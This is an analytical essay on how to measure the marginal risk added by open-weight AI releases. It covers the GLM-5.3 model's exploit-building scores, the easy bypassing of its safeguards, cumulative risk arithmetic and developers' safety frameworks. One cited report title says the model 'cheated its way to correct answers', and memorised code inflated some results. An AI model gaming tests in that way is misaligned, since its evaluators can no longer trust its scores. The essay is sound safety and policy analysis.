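All of the assessors had some interest in the results. Z.ai wants customers, so it gains from high scores. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells restricted access to its own models, so it benefits if people see an open rival as dangerous. CAISI is part of the US government and published its assessment on September 17, nine days after the government accused Z.ai of distilling American models. Irregular, a security company, has a commercial interest in demand for AI testing. Japan's AI Safety Institute is probably the least involved in these rivalries.

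Their results for exploit building nevertheless agree closely. Z.ai's 54.4% corresponds to about 8.7 of the 16 points available on ExploitBench. Japan's institute measured 8.34, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). CAISI got about 9.8, but it took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made one. Bias therefore probably doesn't explain much of GLM-5.3's measured ability. CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Fasano and colleagues quote this finding in Anthropic's September 29 assessment.

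The Japanese institute's first run could have led an assessor to conclude that GLM-5.3 added nothing to the existing open baseline. GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it got no credit for whatever it had written. The institute changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, then tested both models again. GLM-5.3 rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2 to 3.37.

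The institute's figure for Opus 4.8, 5.22 points, is the same as in its previous report, so it apparently comes from before the changes. That may slightly favour GLM-5.3 in the comparison. Even so, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced of five levels of exploit on eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. Running all 41 tasks cost about $679 at commercial prices, or less than $17 a task.

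A baseline can go out of date quickly, as the same institute's reports show. On October 2, it reported that the spread of advanced exploit-building ability to open-weight models was limited. It had tested GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 had been available for five weeks when the report came out. The institute published new results on October 30.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 simulated scenarios that required the model to plan several dependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once each, the company's best result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular had first seen similar progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That puts GLM-5.3 about eight months behind, slightly more than the six to seven months that Lee and Barry estimated.

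These tests may overstate GLM-5.3's ability to attack unfamiliar software, for two reasons. First, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them, and memorised code contributed to the answer in roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. Remembering the original code can help the model spot a planted change, but not a flaw that was there from the start. Second, ExploitBench uses flaws that were already public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included the fixes or even working exploits. This matters less for attackers who target known flaws on unpatched computers.

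ExploitBench also runs V8 on its own, without the sandbox that a browser uses to contain a compromised component. Taking control of V8 is therefore only part of a successful attack on Chrome. GLM-5.3 failed to compromise Chrome in Epoch AI's experiments.

### How much difference the safeguards made

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic chose both the attacks and the comparison, but other results also suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. The model refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Epoch AI's researchers encountered no refusals either.

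The reporters Baptista and Chen describe three kinds of protection that Z.ai had added: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. The other two protect Z.ai's own service, so someone who runs the model privately can leave them out. They can also get around the trained refusals, as NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, noted of GLM-5.2. The 64% to 100% range therefore mainly describes how little the safeguards hinder people who don't modify the model.

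Fasano and colleagues conclude that these lax safeguards "significantly increase" the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. That conclusion is fair if the baseline is Fable 5, a more capable model whose safeguards are much harder to bypass, but less so if the baseline is an earlier open model. GLM-5.2 already complied with harmful requests, so the risk GLM-5.3 adds over that model comes from its greater ability.

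Hardware limits who can use that ability privately. The full model takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and the smallest compressed version Cornelißen lists is 217 gigabytes, with a clear loss of quality. A mid-sized version just fits on a desktop computer costing about €10,000. Cornelißen argues that anyone who can afford such equipment could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model, so the release lowered the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggested. The price comparison is right, but a commercial provider can refuse requests or close the account, as Cornelißen acknowledges. The Japanese institute also cites reports that some attackers have avoided the cost of hardware by installing open-weight models on cloud systems they had broken into.

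### Did attacks increase after the release?

Lambert, an AI newsletter writer sympathetic to open models, tried to judge the effect of GLM-5.3 from what happened after its release. In an essay of October 6, Lambert argued that the model had crossed the ability threshold set by Mythos Preview, but that little had visibly changed in the month since Z.ai published the weights. Blanco likewise reported no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by that date. Lambert concluded from this that a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have clearly increased attacks but would only have accelerated existing trends.

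The argument switches between two baselines. A quiet September is evidence about the effect of adding GLM-5.3 in late August, when defenders had already had more than four months to prepare with Mythos Preview. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before defenders had done most of that preparation. If that preparation helped keep September quiet, an April leak could have done much more harm.

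A lack of attributed attacks is also weak evidence. Anthropic can search its own records for misuse of Claude, but no company can see what people do with GLM-5.3 on private hardware. Closed models will therefore tend to appear in public reports of misuse more often than open ones, even if attackers use both equally. Attackers may also need more than a month to turn a new model into successful operations. The quiet month does count against the prediction that releasing such a model would cause immediate and widespread disruption regardless of what defenders had done beforehand.

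A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures then followed in October, including PHP2Shell and one affecting GitLab, a platform that companies use to store and manage code. Some people called it "Black October". By October 25, Lambert and a colleague, Florian Brand, were asking on a podcast whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and cybersecurity (episode introduced in Lambert 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*). Five days later, Lambert published a longer reconsideration.

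Lambert largely stood by the original argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert had used the word "fine" for a world with an open-weight Mythos, but that now seemed a poor description of an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not catastrophe. But Lambert still stressed that finding an exploit is only one step. In Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, for example, an attacker would still have to get the victim to visit a malicious website.

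The October disclosures don't show how much GLM-5.3 contributed. A disclosure means someone found a flaw and made it public, which is often the work of defenders. Lambert's best guess was that more people and resources had gone into finding and fixing flaws. Epoch AI's count of published flaws had also started rising by June, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

The customary 90-day disclosure period also suggests that some of the October disclosures had other causes. A flaw found with GLM-5.3 on the day Z.ai released the weights, and kept private for the full 90 days, would have become public on November 26. For flaws that reached the end of that period in late October, the 90 days began in late July, before Z.ai released the weights. Software makers often disclose flaws sooner, once they have a fix, so GLM-5.3 could still account for some of the October disclosures.

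| Event | Link to GLM-5.3 | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in published flaws by June | None, because it came before the release | Closed models, including Mythos Preview, and more work by defenders |
| More than 2,400 flaws reported by Z.ai in August | Z.ai found them with its own GLM models | The company did not need to publish the weights to find them |
| Working attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's tests | Direct, but in a research setting | Skilled researchers and a costly test environment also helped |
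| Disclosures in October | Unknown | Closed models, other open models, defenders' searches and disclosure deadlines |
| Suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October | Unknown | Cryptocurrency companies have a long history of thefts |

The second row matters for estimating the benefits of the release. Z.ai reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). SC Media describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. Z.ai found them before publishing the weights. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which it could have done while keeping the model private. These are benefits of developing GLM-5.3, not marginal benefits of releasing its weights. The marginal benefits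 include what defenders have since found by running the model themselves and its usefulness to people whose legitimate security work closed models refuse.

Companies that investigate break-ins could provide better evidence about the harm by recording which model an attacker used whenever they can tell. Researchers could also compare attacks on known flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit in tests with attacks on similar flaws that it can't. If attacks on the flaws it can exploit rose faster after August 28, that would suggest the model had contributed. Researchers would still have to account for closed models, many of which can probably exploit the same flaws.

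## How can releases that each add little add up to a large risk?

GLM-5.3 was the third strong open-weight model in three months. On CyberGym, GLM-5.2 scored 77.2%, Kimi K3 80.0% and GLM-5.3 84.5%. An assessor who compared each model with the one before it would have recorded increases of 2.8 and 4.5 percentage points. They would have seen the full increase of 7.3 points only by adding the two figures or keeping GLM-5.2 as the baseline.

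In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) warn that releases that each add little risk could add up to an unacceptable danger. Each release can raise a post-AI baseline for the next one, so every model can look safe while the combined risk keeps growing. A fixed pre-AI baseline keeps that growth visible. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

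Tse and colleagues recommend that developers state their baseline, share more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Preparing to reduce the risk is especially hard for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release. They accept that if a released model later proves too dangerous, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, for example through better defences.

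### Eight releases that all pass the test

Suppose a rule allows any release that adds less than 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of some attack. The chance starts at 2%, and eight releases each add 2 points.

| Release (invented figures) | Risk afterwards | Increase over the latest baseline | Increase over the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
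| Third | 8% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 10% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 12% | 2 points | 10 points |
| Sixth | 14% | 2 points | 12 points |
| Seventh | 16% | 2 points | 14 points |
| Eighth | 18% | 2 points | 16 points |

Each release follows the rule, but the risk still rises from 2% to 18%. A limit of 10 percentage points above the fixed baseline would have allowed the first five releases and blocked the sixth.

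The figures in the third column are all correct, and they add up to the 16 points in the last column. The moving baseline is a problem only if nobody adds up the increases. A European transport principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This avoids the problem because it allows no increase in danger, however often regulators apply it.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to "exponential growth" in the total risk. That depends on how the rule states the limit. If the limit is in percentage points, as in the table, the risk can grow only linearly. If each release may raise the existing risk by 20%, the total can roughly double every four releases, going from 2% to 8.6% after eight releases and 37% after sixteen.

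Defenders can slow the growth in risk. If they removed 1.5 points after each of the eight releases, the total would reach only 6%. Many small steps may therefore be safer than one large step, provided defenders have enough time between them. The three models above came out about a month apart, much less than the 90 days software makers customarily get to fix a single flaw.

### How measurement errors hide the growth

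Assessors may also fail to detect the small increases from one model to the next. On a test with 100 questions, two models have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Suppose four models in a row score 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%. Each developer after the first can truthfully report no significant difference from the previous model, although the last model scores 15 points higher than the first. Assessors would see the trend if they also compared every new model with the first one.

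Small increases in risk could easily add up to a large one in practice. In Wallace and colleagues' gpt-oss tests, some confidence intervals were several points wide, which made it hard to tell whether two models were equally capable.

A second error comes from using the best existing model as the baseline. Suppose five existing models would all score 50 on a perfect test, but random error typically moves each measured score by about 5 points. The highest of the five measured scores will average about 56, because the assessor has picked the luckiest result. A new model with a true score of 54 will usually seem to add nothing, even though it adds 4 points. Retesting the apparent leader on fresh questions and using only the second score would remove this bias.

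Wallace and colleagues called for attention to absolute risk because small increases from successive releases can add up. They thought that even small open-weight models might eventually reach OpenAI's High capability level if progress continued at a similar pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can "compound over time into substantial increases in total risk". Tse and colleagues repeat the warning and advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

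These warnings are not all independent, since Tse and colleagues cite the safety report, which cites Alaga and Chen. The arithmetic behind the warnings is sound, but it can't show how much total risk past open-weight releases have added.

### Which release is responsible?

Even if everyone agrees on the total, they may disagree about how much of it each release caused. Suppose models A and B are interchangeable. An attacker succeeds 2% of the time with neither model, and 8% of the time with either one or both. Together the models have added 6 points, which an assessor could divide in at least three ways:

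- **By order of release.** The first model gets all 6 points and the second gets 0.
- **By removing one model at a time.** Each model gets 0, because the attacker could still use the other one.
- **By an equal split.** Each model gets 3 points.

The equal split is an example of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. It takes every possible order in which the models could have appeared, works out what each model would have added in that order, and averages the results. In the notation used for toolsets:

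**A's share = ½ × [V(K + A) − V(K)] + ½ × [V(K + B + A) − V(K + B)]**

Model A adds 6 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 3. The other model's share is also 3 because the two models are identical. If one model added more than the other, it would get a larger share.

The three methods also give different results when the models are complements. For example, either model alone might raise the attacker's chance of success from 2% to 3%, while the two together raise it to 8%.

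| Method (invented figures, A released first) | Interchangeable models | Complementary models |
|---|---|---|
| Order of release | A 6, B 0 (total 6) | A 1, B 5 (total 6) |
| Removing one at a time | A 0, B 0 (total 0) | A 5, B 5 (total 10) |
| Shapley value | A 3, B 3 (total 6) | A 3, B 3 (total 6) |

Together, the models added 6 points in both cases. Removing one model at a time misses the whole increase in the first case and counts some of it twice in the second. The contributions measured by the other two methods always add up to the right total.

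The best method depends on what the answer is for. A developer deciding whether to publish B after A is already out should attribute risk by order of release, as a post-AI baseline does, because that shows what the decision would change. The Shapley value is better suited to sharing out a cost, such as a fund for improving defences, and can mislead a developer who is deciding about a release. If someone published a third interchangeable model, its Shapley share would be 2 points even though it left the total risk unchanged, and the shares of A and B would fall from 3 to 2. The Shapley value is also laborious to calculate, since ten models can form 1,024 combinations, including the one with no models.

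Removing one contributor at a time resembles a standard legal test of causation, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* states as "but for the model, would the harm have occurred?" If two models are interchangeable, the harm would still have occurred if only one of them had been missing, so neither counts as a cause under this test.

Williams and colleagues use an example about asbestos to show that courts sometimes hold a company liable even when the harm would have happened without it. A worker has jobs at five companies' asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the other four. Assigning responsibility by the order of exposure would blame only the second company, while the Shapley value would give each company a fifth of the responsibility. In some jurisdictions,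 courts would hold all five liable for failing to protect the worker.

Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to harming one person, for instance through sexual images made without consent. They also suggest that a company would find it harder to call a risk unforeseeable if it had guarded against that risk and then weakened its safeguards to match a rival. They don't offer a full legal analysis, and the comparison is limited because an employer has direct duties to its workers, while a developer may never have dealt with either the attacker or the victim.

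### A shared budget from a fixed date

A regulator can use a shared budget to limit total risk without deciding how much of it each release is responsible for. Suppose the regulator allows risk to rise by up to 10 points above its level on a fixed date. Each release uses as many points as it adds to the total at the time. Of the two interchangeable models, the first would use 6 points and the second none, so a redundant release could still go ahead. In the series of eight, the first five would use up the whole budget.

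The sixth developer could reasonably object, because its model adds no more than the first one did. A first-come, first-served budget also gives developers a reason to hurry. A regulator could reduce that pressure by setting aside part of the budget for each year.

A regulator could also let developers offset the risk a release adds by reducing risk elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues describe a risk-management principle, "globally at least equivalent", which accepts a new risk if an equal or greater reduction has offset it. An open-weight developer might, for example, pay for repairs to widely used software before publishing a model that is good at hacking. The regulator would then have to judge whether the repairs offset the new risk, which is at least as hard as measuring that risk.

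*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests making a limit stricter when it covers a smaller part of the total risk. American rocket launches used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the old total of 90 in a million. By the same reasoning, if society will accept an increase of 10 points and expects eight releases, each release can add 1.25 points on average, so the 3-point rule in the example was too loose from the start.

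Nobody knows in advance how many releases there will be, which is a reason to limit the added risk per period of time instead of per release. A limit per release resembles aviation's limits on risk per flight-hour, which allow total accidents to grow as people fly more.

A budget also needs an authority to run it. In American aviation, the regulator, not each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Open-weight AI has no such authority, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge each kind of risk separately. A series of models could therefore stay within the separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud while the combined harm became unacceptable.

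Measuring from a fixed date also becomes harder over time. Assessors can keep old open-weight models and rerun them, but they can't recreate the defences of 2023 or easily find people who have never used AI. For some harms, they could start from historical records, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does.

### When does matching a riskier rival add nothing?

Defending a release as redundant means assuming that attackers gain nothing from a second model as capable as one they already have. Williams and colleagues examine this assumption for developers who weaken their safeguards because a rival's equally capable model has weaker ones. They identify three conditions that would have to hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same, and say there may be others. Publishing a model's weights is an extreme way to weaken its safeguards, so the conditions also apply to open-weight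 releases.

| Condition | Assessment by Williams and colleagues | What it means for an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the rival's riskier model | Questionable | A famous developer may attract attackers who had never heard of the rival |
| Attackers can switch to that model easily | Questionable | Switching between open models is often easy, but the new one may need less hardware or skill |
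| The two models are no more useful together than apart | Unlikely | Both will comply once someone removes their refusals, but they may still have different strengths |

A release can add a lot of risk just by making more attackers aware of strong models. Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers, and each succeeds 2% of the time without a strong model and 8% of the time with one. If 30 of them know about a rival's model and use it, about 3.8 attacks will succeed. If a better-known developer then publishes an equally capable model and 80 attackers use one or the other, about 6.8 will succeed. Comparing the two models' abilities would show no difference, but the second release would add about three successful attacks.

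The third condition may hold more often between two open-weight models than between an open and a closed one. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, much of the benefit of combining models came from pairing a capable model that refused with a weaker one that complied. Two open-weight models that don't refuse don't complement each other in that way.

Before relying on the three conditions, a developer also has to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, for example, it applied stronger protections without having established that the model needed them. A developer that relies on a rival's publicity may overestimate the rival's model and wrongly conclude that its own would add no risk. If the rival's model is open-weight, the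 developer can at least download it and test it properly.

Standards could fall even if every developer measured risk perfectly. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In a "race to the bottom", one careless developer releases a dangerous model and the others quickly weaken their safeguards to remain competitive, so the least responsible company sets the standard for the whole industry. A race can also start without such a company, as in the earlier example of two developers who each publish because they expect the other to. In the "boiling frog" scenario, many companies each make a small and apparently reasonable concession, and nobody notices the total. The series of eight releases is an example of this second scenario.

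Competition can also raise safety standards. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and staff. This gives a company selling a closed service a reason to keep strong safeguards. The incentive may be weaker for an open-weight release, because other people can remove the safeguards and the developer may earn nothing from most users.

### Should assessors abandon marginal risk?

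The AI researcher David Krueger rejects marginal risk as a justification for dangerous AI development. Krueger imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. Krueger thinks "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but not for endangering everyone's life.

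The example is persuasive, but measuring marginal risk would lead to the same conclusion. If accidents at the two laboratories are independent, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic is 1.99% a month, so the second laboratory adds almost a full percentage point. Marginal risk is near zero only when one danger replaces another, as with two models that are equally useful to an attacker. Williams and colleagues similarly expect misuse to stay constant under certain conditions, but think the chance of losing control of an AI system could roughly double if a second risky system joined the first.

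They also note that people in biosecurity do sometimes reason about marginal risk. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may seem fairly low, but the same would not be true of a new pathogen. However, those laboratories work under strict regulation, unlike AI developers.

Krueger's practical objections apply more directly to open-weight models. A developer can satisfy any limit on marginal risk by adding the same risk over the same time in smaller releases. A release that adds 6 points would break the 3-point rule, but three releases of 2 points each would not. Risk also adds up across developers, so ten companies that each add 1 point a month together add 10. A limit on how fast each developer may add risk would solve the first problem but not the second. More broadly, Krueger argues that accepting marginal risk as normal makes it harder for developers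 to agree not to build unacceptably dangerous systems.

One reader replied that developers believe they are improving the chances of a good outcome, and don't justify their work by saying they add little risk. Krueger answered that the objection was to using marginal risk as an official standard, whatever individual developers believe.

Krueger had reasoned that because there are between three and ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. Another reader challenged this arithmetic with an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so removing one lowers the risk by only 2.9 points, far less than a third of the total.

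Krueger accepted the correction, but it supports the wider complaint. Each of the three developers could truthfully report a marginal risk of 2.9 points even if catastrophe was very likely. The three figures add up to less than 9 points, for the same reason that removing interchangeable models one at a time gives each a score of zero. The example concerns loss of control, but the same thing can happen with misuse when attackers have several good models to choose from.

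### The best case for a moving baseline

The strongest argument for a moving baseline is that refusing a redundant release may give up benefits without preventing any harm. Suppose attackers can already download an equally capable model, and all three conditions from Williams and colleagues hold. If a second developer keeps its weights private, attackers lose nothing, but a hospital may lose the chance to run the model on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. Speakers of a minority language may lose a model they could have adapted, and safety researchers would have one fewer model to study.

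A developer can't identify such cases with a fixed baseline. In the series of eight releases, the last one left the risk 16 points above its starting level. A ninth release that added nothing would also leave it 16 points above, so a developer looking only at that figure could not tell the two releases apart. Once earlier releases have pushed the total past a fixed limit, every later model will appear to break it, even one that is safer than anything already available.

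No single developer controls the total risk. If a company holds back after other releases have brought that total to the acceptable limit, it bears all the losses from its restraint and the total stays the same. It is reasonable to judge a company by how its own decision changes the risk, and to make governments or industry bodies responsible for the total.

This defence covers only redundant releases, and none of the eight in the example was redundant, since each added 2 points to what attackers could already do. Some developers also have more control over the total than the argument suggests, because they publish many models. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 within about three months and could have reported their combined effect. If every developer reported the combined effect of its releases since a fixed date, none could hide a large increase by dividing it into small steps.

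That would still not stop eight different developers from adding 2 points each. Someone would have to track the total across all developers and have the power to stop the sixth release before it happened, because no one could withdraw the weights afterwards.

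## What do company frameworks and laws say about comparing with other models?

No authority limits the total risk from open-weight releases, so for now developers mostly choose their own baselines. Many publish a safety framework, which sets out the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without further precautions. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen of these in October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models.

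Companies use their frameworks to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, and then whether its safeguards are good enough. The baseline can differ between these two decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic judge some dangers against the tools available in a past year, but let other developers' conduct affect how they respond to those dangers. A company can therefore conclude that a model is dangerous and still release it with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise have required.

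### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a section on marginal risk. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then require less of its own models, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four things it would do first:

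- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI can meet the first condition more easily when the rival's model is open-weight, because it can download the model and test it. But the last condition is then very easy to meet. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests and the rival's model stops none, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 5% and still be more protective. The main remaining test is whether the overall risk would "meaningfully" increase, and Williams and colleagues note that companies don't explain how they would determine this.

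The last condition is much harder to meet if OpenAI publishes weights itself, since attackers can remove the refusals from both models. The gpt-oss release wasn't a test of this, because OpenAI had judged the model to be below High capability.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. A model reaches Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT did not exist then, so this is close to a pre-AI baseline. Tier 1 includes models with a minimal advantage over public information or search engines, but OpenAI gives no date for that baseline.

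The missing date matters because search engines now include AI answers. Suppose novices succeed at a task 1% of the time with 2021 tools, 6% with today's search engines and 7% with a new model. The model adds 6 points over the 2021 baseline but only 1 point over current search, so it could fit either tier depending on the baseline.

None of the tiers in OpenAI's new document uses a competitor's model as its baseline. But the document doesn't cancel the Preparedness Framework's conditions for lowering safeguards, since OpenAI (2026) says the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

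### What became of Anthropic's clause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception to say it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little extra risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this clause alongside a public commitment to keep risks below acceptable levels.

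Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plan includes maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic aims to stay in line with the stricter industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, but it does not commit to following them on its own.

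Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if a rival was careless, but it now starts from its own plan and takes on stricter obligations if rivals are careful. Those obligations could stop applying if just one developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, depending on which developers Anthropic considers relevant.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it concedes that this has not yet happened. It also says its previous policy committed it to acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did, which overlooks the clause that let it lower its safeguards.

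In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI gives the rewrite qualified support. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but that the net effect depends partly on how other companies react. The new policy also requires regular Risk Reports on the overall level of risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks their main aim is to be candid about the whole picture, including models that pose a large absolute risk but add little marginal risk. If Anthropic does this, readers will at least be able to see the total risk, which a marginal figure leaves out.

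Anthropic has kept a fixed baseline for one threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if the model can replace scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Unlike OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this one includes GPT-4, so the same new model could add less risk by Anthropic's standard than by OpenAI's.

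### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's 2025 framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a path to a catastrophe. A model met the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

Suppose models A and B are equally capable, and a small group could use either to carry out an attack that it could not manage otherwise. If both are available, removing only one would not prevent the attack, because the group could use the other. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, so neither meets the threshold, even though the group could not carry it out without at least one of them. The "but for" test of legal causation has the same gap.

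The order of release also matters. If Meta had developed A before B existed, A would have met the threshold and Meta would have had to stop. Once a rival published B, A would no longer have met the threshold, even though A had not changed.

Meta replaced most of this test in April 2026. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A and B could both meet that standard. Meta kept the old wording in one part of the critical threshold, for deployments whose risk it cannot mitigate.

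The new standard may instead overstate the added risk. If model A's weights are already public, model B could be a material factor in an attack that would have happened anyway. Meta would then have to treat B as high-risk, even if releasing it would add no risk. "Material" is also vague enough that two assessors could disagree about the same evidence.

At the same time, Meta relaxed its responses to risky models. It changed the response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the response to a critical-risk model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The mitigations must reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta says that for an open-weight release it considers attackers who can train the model further, so refusals that are easy to remove should not be enough as mitigation.

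Meta's framework still mixes two baselines. To decide which catastrophes to cover, Meta asks whether an outcome is "net new", meaning people could not achieve it with existing tools if they had no general-purpose AI. But it defines an uplift study as one whose control group has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If 1% of novices succeed without AI, 6% with existing models and 7% with Meta's new one, the study would show a gain of 1 percentage point, which excludes the 5 points existing models had already added.

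These rules may soon apply to a real release. In August 2026, Meta said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026)). Meta's framework calls for an updated safety report when a model moves from closed to open release, and for such reports to include results from comparable models. Publishing this report would be an improvement on 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models to date that year without a public assessment against its own framework.

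### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the company may relax its recommended security for a model's weights if the model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This reasoning is sound when the public model is open-weight, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download a similarly capable one. It is weaker when the public model is a closed service, because its developer can still monitor or ban users, while no one can control how stolen weights are used.

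An earlier version, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes, was stricter. It allowed comparison only with models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The only test in the later wording is whether the other models have weaker security, which does not show whether they are safe.

Microsoft's February 2025 framework considers what a model adds to currently available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". This is a post-AI baseline that rises with every strong open release. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit building, the baseline would have been Kimi K3's 32.2% before the release of GLM-5.3 and 54.4% afterwards. A new model scoring 55% would therefore have exceeded the baseline by 22.8 percentage points in July but by only 0.6 in September.

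Under Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, the question is whether a model gives material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues note that these tools might include other models. In Amazon's large 2026 trial, however, the control group had only a search engine, which suggests the company reads its rule more strictly than the wording requires.

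| Company and version | Baseline or comparison | What other developers' models can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Tools of 2021 for help with known biological and chemical threats | OpenAI may lower safeguards after a rival's release, on conditions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Best models of 2023, as an example, for novel weapons | Anthropic takes on some stricter obligations only if others do |
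| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | Google may protect its weights less strictly |
| Meta, April 2026 | No general-purpose AI when choosing which harms to cover; existing AI models in uplift studies | Better existing models reduce the uplift a study finds |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | Each strong open release raises the baseline |
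| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and tools such as internet search | Unclear, because "existing tools" may or may not include AI models |

### The industry's worry about risk creep

All six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has warned that marginal baselines can lead to "risk creep", in which small increases from many models add up. The Forum also notes that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone else.

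It also describes problems with fixed baselines. A developer that keeps to the 2023 standard could fall behind competitors that don't, and may be unable to maintain it without industry-wide rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If criminals get better conventional hacking tools, comparing today's attacks with those of 2023 would overstate how much of the increase is due to AI.

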